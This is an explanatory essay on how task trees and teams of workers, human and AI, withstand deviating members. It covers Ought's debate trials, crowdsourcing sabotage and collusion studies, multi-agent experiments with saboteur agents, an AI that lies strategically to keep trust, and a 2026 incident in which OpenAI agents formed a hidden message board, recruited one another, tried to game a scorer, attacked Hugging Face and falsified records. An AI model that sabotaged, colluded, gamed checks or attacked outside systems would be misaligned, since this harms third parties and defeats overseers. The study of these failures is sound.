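Ought suggested allowing explanations in rebuttals, simplifying each step, and building larger trees, but it hadn't tested these changes. Explanations would let an honest expert point out missing evidence, though they would also give a deceiver more room to persuade if both sides could write them.

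The trial had other weaknesses. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and chose claims to suit a depth-2 argument. The instructions changed slightly along the way, and many judges rated several steps of the same argument. Evans (2020) announced the results on a forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later asked there whether this was Ought's final update on the experiments, saying that he could find nothing more recent and that the results didn't seem very conclusive to him.

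### A deceiver outside the tree

In the bus example, Ought's malicious expert would be a lobbyist who gives the workers documents, while all thirteen workers try to serve the town. The trials therefore test whether honest workers can stop misleading evidence from moving up the tree. They don't test what happens when a judge lies about a rating or writes questions meant to recruit the judges below. In the film trial, judges gave only a rating and an explanation, and no judge read another's answer.

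The deceiver also faced obstacles that a deviating worker often wouldn't. Quotations had to be real, and an opponent who had read the whole text could answer each argument. In the basic tree, a leaf who reports a false price has no opponent, and the parent may be unable to check it.

The most accurate setting, which used roughly the lowest rating for each step, would have been especially vulnerable to a hostile judge. Suppose three judges rate a sound step at 80 per cent and a hostile one rates it at zero. Under that setting the step fails, and so does the whole argument. Using the rating a quarter of the way up from the lowest would give 60 per cent, which passes, but that setting was less accurate with honest judges. Each depth-2 argument received about 32 ratings, so if one rating in a hundred came from a hostile judge, about 27 per cent of arguments would include at least one. A hostile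 judge who wanted a false claim accepted would have less power, because a high rating can't cancel another judge's low one.

Later trials also did not put a deceiver inside a tree of workers. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment in which half of New York University's debate team was paid to argue about a story before judges who hadn't read it. The judges did significantly better when they heard a debate than when they heard a single adviser, and they had a better sense of how likely they were to be right.

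### The test that somebody suggested

The discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* raised a harder test. The essay argues that workers who see only small pieces of a task would lose their sense of what a user wants, just as they would lose the translator's understanding of whole sentences, and would take requests too literally.

One participant worried that workers without context would approve actions that anyone who saw the whole plan would recognise as deceptive. The participant suggested that Ought test this with a malicious expert who recommends deceptive or power-seeking actions to an agent in a simulated world. A tree of these workers would have to detect every such action.

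The reply was that the agent must have had some reason for choosing a bad recommendation, and that the tree might be able to find that reason. For example, the agent might have run a simulation and found that it could punch a human and take control of its own rewards. If there were two experts, the honest one could point this out, so the judge wouldn't have to discover it alone. The person replying said that the test would be interesting, but that there were no plans to run it.

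None of the Ought trials described above ran this test. The album trials came closest, since they set a malicious expert against a tree of judges, but the experts argued about what a text said instead of recommending actions. Detecting every bad action is also a much stricter standard. If a tree misses one in 25 bad actions, as the best result for film reviews might suggest, an adviser who makes 25 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

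### Careless workers and a checking stage

Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, a word processor that sends text to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They found that roughly 30 per cent of the work on open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as possible, such as correcting one letter in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, and one replaced an adjective with a list of ten. Workers also introduced errors, such as calling the novel *Of Mice and Men* a film.

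To control this, they split editing into three stages, which they called Find-Fix-Verify:

1. About ten workers mark passages that need attention. A passage goes forward if at least 20 per cent of them mark it.
2. Three to five other workers each rewrite the passage.
3. Three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Nobody who wrote one may vote.

The researchers tested the method on proofreading and on shortening text.

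| Stage | Proofreading | Shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Workers marked 33 of 49 errors | Workers marked about two passages per paragraph |
| Fix | 28 of 62 suggestions were ungrammatical | 37 of 126 suggestions were ungrammatical |
| Verify | The chosen version fixed 29 of the 33 errors | Voters removed 19 of the 37 bad suggestions and 15 of the 89 good ones |

In the shortening test, voting reduced the share of ungrammatical suggestions only from 29 per cent to 20 per cent (18 of the 92 that survived the vote). The voters were wrong about 26 per cent of the time, so their work was hardly more reliable than the work they were checking.

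The vote worked much better in proofreading, although 45 per cent of the suggestions were bad. The proofreading voters had to choose the best correction, so they only needed to recognise one good suggestion. In text shortening, the aim was to keep as many good suggestions as possible, so the voters had to find every bad one. A parent who needs one good answer from several children can therefore tolerate more bad work than one who builds all their answers into a report.

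In proofreading, 20 of the 49 errors remained at the end. Workers had missed 16 of those 20 in the first stage, so these never reached the vote. A checker who sees only what earlier workers pass on can't restore what they left out. The low threshold of 20 per cent helps against a hostile worker who wants to hide an error, because two honest workers out of ten are enough to send it forward. But two hostile workers can also send forward a passage with no errors.

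Splitting the work caused some errors by itself. In one technical sentence, two workers shortened parallel phrases without seeing each other's edits. One cut the explanation in brackets and the other cut the main phrase, so the phrases no longer matched. Checking also took many people. A three-paragraph blog post required 158 workers and cost $4.57.

### Workers hired to spoil another task

Bernstein and colleagues dealt with careless and overeager people, who had no reason to support each other's mistakes. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014), in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, tried to recruit workers to attack a task. They posted two five-cent tasks on Mechanical Turk under different names. One task sent workers to the other and told them what to do there. In all, 1,140 people took part.

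The target task asked workers to type a handwritten word. In one version, the word was clearly "length", but the attackers told workers to type "sun". Significantly fewer people completed this version than a harmless one. Of those who completed it, 28 per cent typed "sun" and the rest typed the right word. In another version, the word was "fun" but was hard to read, and people who had no instructions most often guessed "gun". When the attackers told workers to type "sun", it became the most common answer, and about as many people completed the task as when the attackers asked for nothing.

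The researchers also asked workers to copy the details from a picture of a credit card and hand them over. About 62 per cent did so when the card was obviously fake, and 33 per cent when it looked real.

The 28 per cent figure is the closest these studies come to measuring a recruitment probability. It overstates the share of people who would join because it excludes those who refused to finish. The lie also did no visible harm, and nobody had to recruit anyone else, so the figure can't show whether recruitment would keep spreading down a tree.

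If all the workers on the clear word had come through the attackers, and each independently typed "sun" 28 per cent of the time, a majority vote would return "sun" about 19 per cent of the time with three workers and 14 per cent with five.

Lasecki and colleagues warned that work done in stages may be easier to attack than a single vote. A few people can undo a much larger group's progress by corrupting one contribution and the check that follows it. Suppose one worker in ten belongs to a hostile group, five workers write each edit and three vote on it. There is a 41 per cent chance that at least one writer is hostile and a 2.8 per cent chance that at least two voters are. The group can therefore force through a bad edit about 1.1 per cent of the time. In a document with a hundred such edits, it has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

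Wikipedia limits this damage by keeping earlier versions that later editors can restore. As far as the researchers knew, most multi-stage work on Mechanical Turk had no such protection. They suggested first giving tasks to trusted workers, who would report anything suspicious before a larger group saw the work.

They also considered splitting sensitive material so that no worker sees enough to misuse it. This works against one person but not a group that pools its pieces. A postcode, a sex and a date of birth reveal little separately, but together they identify 87 per cent of people in the United States. Likewise, several deviators in a task tree who compare their narrow questions may work out what the root is deciding.

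### Workers who copy each other

Workers can also collude just to earn money. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) studies people who copy each other's product ratings and change them slightly to avoid detection. These workers don't care which product wins, but their copied ratings can bias the total.

*Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) lists three ways workers can collude: a group may work together and submit one answer, some workers may copy others, or one person may open several accounts. Someone with several accounts can get around the rule in Find-Fix-Verify that nobody may vote on their own work.

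Two colluders among three workers can decide every majority vote. If each worker would be right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of three independent workers is wrong about 22 per cent of the time. If two of them agree to submit the same random answer, the vote is wrong half the time, even though neither prefers the wrong answer.

Identical answers don't prove collusion, because good workers also agree. Song and colleagues therefore compare each pair's rate of agreement with the rate one would expect from their individual accuracy. If H is the chance that a pair colludes on a task, and p is the chance that they would agree while working separately, they agree with probability

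H + (1 − H)p.

Two workers who are each right 95 per cent of the time agree on about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions without colluding. If each is right only 70 per cent of the time, they would agree on 58 per cent without colluding (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), so agreement on 90 per cent suggests that they collude on about three-quarters of the questions. The method estimates the workers' accuracy and the correct answers at the same time, and assumes that most pairs don't collude.

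This requires many questions that both workers have answered. A firm with permanent staff could collect such a record, but each worker in basic HCH answers only one question, so no pair builds one.

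## Teams of AI agents with a deviating member

An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps and may exchange messages with other agents. Researchers can plant a saboteur in a team of agents far more easily than in a team of people, because they can rewrite one agent's instructions, tell the others nothing, and repeat the task hundreds of times. These experiments include a deviator among the workers, which Ought's trials did not.

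### Three shapes of team

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares six existing systems, two for each of three team structures. In a linear team, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchical team, one agent directs the others, which also talk to each other.

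The teams worked on 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences that need common sense to translate, and 80 comparisons of two chatbots' answers. The researchers scored each task from 0 to 100.

The researchers used two methods to make one agent in each team faulty. The first rewrote the agent's instructions so that it kept doing its job but slipped in errors the others were unlikely to notice. The second left the agent unchanged but altered its messages before they reached the other agents, normally by replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message with wrong ones.

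| Shape | Systems and number of agents | Faulty member | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT (5), Self-collaboration (3) | The programmer | 23.7 points |
| Flat | Camel (2), SPP (2 to 5) | The assistant or the programmer | 10.5 points |
| Hierarchical | MAD (3), AgentVerse (4) | A debater or the solver | 5.5 points |

The order was the same for both methods and for both of the models that ran the teams, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The size of the gap is less certain. The paper's conclusion gives the hierarchical teams' loss as 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with 5.5. Part of the gap may also arise because one linear and one flat system did only the programming task, where a faulty agent lowered performance by 22.6 points on average, compared with 4.7 in translation.

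Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical teams did well because the agent at the top sees several versions of the same answer. In MAD, for example, two debaters argue and a judge decides, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still hears from the other. This protection comes from duplicated work, which the bus tree lacks unless the cost worker asks several people for the rival's price.

### A second route for the evidence

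*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Its experiments corrupted messages between agents instead of planting a hostile agent. Flat teams still succeeded 53.0 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent for sequential teams and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical ones.

The flat teams had an extra branch that carried the worker's evidence directly to later agents. In the other two shapes, the evidence had only one route, and the fault blocked it. When both branches of the flat team depended on the same corrupted information, its advantage over the hierarchical team was only 17.5 to 29.4 per cent. So the two studies disagree about hierarchy but agree that a team can survive a bad message if an agent that uses it also receives the same information from elsewhere.

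The extra branch did less to prevent silent failures, which gave no sign of trouble. In a matched set of runs, flat teams failed 32.1 per cent of the time and teams of other shapes about 95 per cent. Silent failures made up 51.6 per cent of the flat teams' failures, but only about 18 per cent of the others'. If both sets of figures describe the same runs, each shape failed silently in about 17 per cent of them, so the extra branch mostly prevented failures that somebody would have noticed anyway.

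*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested what happens when a parent has no second route to the information a worker reports. An attacker misled a worker, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that combines reports as a parent would. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the worker's source. The experiment used five aggregators from three companies, with 150 to 180 items for each. The aggregator repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 cases where the worker was fooled.

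That is a pass-on rate of 99 per cent, though for false answers rather than off-task messages. At that rate, 92 per cent of such errors would survive ten levels. The experiment covered only one level, and a parent with several children might pass on fewer errors. Still, the result supports the earlier point that depth does little to stop a wrong figure.

Giving the aggregators the original source brought the error rate to zero, although the workers below them were as misled as before. In a smaller test, an agent that checked the reports reduced errors without having the source. Errors fell from 15 in 40 to 3 when the checker required the worker to quote the original record, and to 1 when the checker was told only that the stored information might be unreliable. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance.

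### Agents that could have caught the error

Huang and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by telling every agent that it could challenge the work it received, and by adding an inspector that read and corrected every message. On the programming problems, the Self-collaboration team scored 76.2 with no faulty agent and 43.3 after the researchers rewrote one agent's instructions. The score rose to 70.7 when agents could challenge work, 74.4 with the inspector, and 75.0 with both. The combination recovered 96.4 per cent of the loss.

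The agents evidently had the knowledge to find most of the errors but didn't treat it as their job. The remedy needs no extra workers, but it works only if the error is visible in the work itself. For example, a programmer can see that a loop starts at the wrong number, but a cost worker who reads that the rival charges £2.5 million can't learn the true price by objecting.

Some faults helped the team. In one case, an obvious error led another agent to ask for a correction, and the rewritten program also fixed an earlier mistake. Raising the share of bad lines in a message from 40 to 60 per cent improved the results of three teams, because the other agents noticed and asked for a new version. Saboteurs are more effective when they put small errors in every message. They can also add a comment saying that the bug has been corrected, which could mislead all six systems into accepting faulty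 code.

Sabotage did more harm when teams ran on a more capable model. Rewriting an agent's instructions lowered teams' scores by an average of 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 points with GPT-4o, which was better at following an instruction to be subtle.

### A faulty manager

In most of these tests, the faulty agent was the one doing the work. In a smaller comparison on the programming problems, Huang and colleagues moved the fault to an agent that gives instructions. Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who decides what the program should do, and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

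Both results suggest that bad questions sent down do more damage than bad answers sent up. Camel's assistant had trouble recognising harmful instructions because its role was to follow them. But the evidence is weak. The gap of four or five points in each team amounts to seven or eight problems out of 164, which could be chance. Camel's instructor also produces the team's final output, so it is the root as well as the delegator. None of these experiments tests the same deviator at the leaf, middle and root of a deep tree.

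### A teammate that is honest when it pays

A saboteur who is always wrong soon loses its influence. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, studied an AI that tries to keep its influence while doing harm. They recruited 75 university students in 25 teams of three and gave each team an AI assistant. The teams played 25 rounds of trivia, each in four steps:

1. The players chose how difficult the question should be.
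2. Each player answered alone and stated how confident they were.
3. The players saw the AI's answer, discussed the question, and divided points among themselves and the AI according to how much they trusted each answer.
4. They learned the right answer. The team's score was the number of points they had given to whoever was right.

The AI was right 75 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds. For the last fifteen, it was hostile without the players' knowledge and decided each round whether to lie. When it lied, it sided with the player who had been most accurate so far, provided that player was wrong, so the lie looked like agreement with the team's best player.

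To choose when to do harm, the AI had to predict how trust would change. Twelve teams faced a version that used a simple formula, in which trust rises with right answers and falls with wrong ones. Thirteen faced a version that used a small neural network fitted to data from players. Compared with the first ten rounds, scores fell significantly with the neural network (p < 0.01). They also fell with the formula, but that could have been chance (p = 0.12).

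Players may get tired, which weakens the comparison between early and late rounds. But tiredness should affect both groups, and the neural network, which predicted trust better than the formula, did significantly more harm (p < 0.05).

The players became suspicious and gave the AI's choices fewer points as the hostile rounds went on, but by then it had done them a good deal of harm. They didn't learn to rely more on their best player or less on their worst. Musaffar and colleagues also gave several language models the records of the games and asked them to divide the points. The hostile rounds significantly lowered every model's score. The two models that reason step by step lost the most, partly because they had scored highest before the attack.

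This attack requires repeated interactions, which the basic tree doesn't allow. It might work for longer among permanent staff than it did in the game, because the students learned the right answer after every round, while a town may wait years to find out whether it chose the right bus company.

### Assistants who all recommend the same thing

Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025), in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, tested one honest decision-maker advised by several deviators. An AI agent played a doctor, and other agents advised it on 50 clinical questions. The advisers colluded to agree on a harmful prescription. Without protection, the doctor gave harmful recommendations in up to 100 per cent of cases. When a further agent checked each decision against clinical guidelines, accuracy returned to 100 per cent.

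The doctor is like a parent in the tree who gives several children the same question. That arrangement protected the hierarchical teams from one faulty member, but here it made matters worse because the doctor took agreement as evidence. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on the security of such teams, warns more generally that a group may agree strongly even when its evidence is compromised or comes from a single source.

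The successful check, like the aggregators' access to the source, worked because it didn't rely on the advisers. It also needed an honest checker and a reliable standard. Medical guidelines provide such a standard for many prescriptions, but a town has nothing comparable for determining who would gain or lose from a new bus operator.

### A message board that nobody planned

In all these experiments, the experimenters arranged the deviation. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI began working together against their instructions without anyone having arranged it. OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work on its own problem in isolation.

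According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents then exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

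Any agent that found the board could read it and write on it. These agents didn't form a task tree. They were more like leaf agents that no longer needed a parent to pass messages between them.

The agents had begun leaving each other messages before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking others about a missing file. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared software service, and engineers happened to erase the message board when they rebuilt the service. Staff elsewhere in the company had seen an agent using the board in late May, but the people who handled the outage didn't realise what it was.

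The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by the next day. That evening, an agent concluded that its problem was impossible, noticed signs of other agents at work, and left a request for help where they could see it. Three hours after its request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent didn't know that others had started a smaller board about five hours before its request.

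*SoK* notes that the spread of bad behaviour depends on what remains after its source is gone. In this case, the old messages were gone, but the new agents had the same tendencies, the same kind of problem and the same shared service. They started again from nothing at least twice in one day. OpenAI believes the tendencies came from training in which it let some agents delegate work and talk to each other. METR did not investigate the training.

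### How the others joined

Many agents were stuck on problems that OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 198 of the 898 problems but 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the problems can't be solved in the intended way. An agent with an impossible problem searched widely for a way to cheat and often found the board.

There it found other agents also looking for a way to make the automatic scorer accept an illegitimate solution. They assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. It didn't, so most of this work could not have raised their scores.

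About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same problem as the founder introduced itself, received the founder's notes and began to act as a manager, handing out work to other agents. While active, it wrote roughly one in ten of all assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their computing allowance and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own runs.

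One such agent promised to take part, then tried to wait two hours. Another agent told it that its own chances were already spoiled and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have given in.

Direct recruitment was not the main reason for joining the attack, though. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

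| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them showed that an early step worked. Most of the agents that joined seem to have done so because they saw a chance to get something they already wanted, so the incident is a poor guide to the recruitment probability q.

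Workers that share an aim may cooperate while asking for little in return. METR found only a few explicit trades, and no agent that concentrated on its own problems while encouraging others to do the general work. Agents passed on discoveries without asking for anything back, and some gave up their own runs.

Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes some that called the attack unethical and left. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. But objections rarely changed much. For example, one agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to harm outside systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

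Many of the doubts quoted in the reports appear in an agent's private reasoning, while agents posted their discoveries to the board. Newcomers therefore probably read much more about what worked than about whether to do it. This imbalance could arise without anyone intending it.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the explanations. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model made up about 5 per cent of the participants. METR could not rule out that the model misled it. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The earlier proposal to have inspectors read each worker's transcript assumes that workers can't falsify the records in it.

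The two accounts aren't fully independent either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, and OpenAI chose the period the assessors examined.

### What people would do differently

The results about routes and sources should apply to people, because they concern what a worker can know. A person in the parent role who has one report and no access to the source is in the same position as the aggregator. Similarly, Ought's judges accepted false claims because they couldn't see what the quotations left out. But nothing in these experiments suggests that people would fail at the same rates, such as by repeating 99 per cent of a colleague's errors. A programmer who has worked with a careless manager, for example, may question instructions that Camel's assistant followed.

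A board like this could also start among human employees. An employer who sets impossible targets and treats an honest "I can't" as failure gives many employees the same reason to cheat. If they can leave each other notes, one request for help may be enough to start them cooperating. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken. In a task tree, the equivalent is a parent that accepts "I could not make progress" as a proper answer.

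People would probably respond more slowly and with less unity. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same internal model. They often understood very short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, and METR suggests this was because they were the same or similar systems working on similar problems. People hired separately would need longer explanations and would have less reason to trust them. Someone asked to sacrifice a job for the group would usually want something in return, and might fear prosecution.

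People would also find it harder to keep such an attack quiet. If 700 people joined an attack and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would is less than one in a thousand. This calculation doesn't hold for 700 near-copies of an AI agent, because they can all stay silent for the same reason. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.
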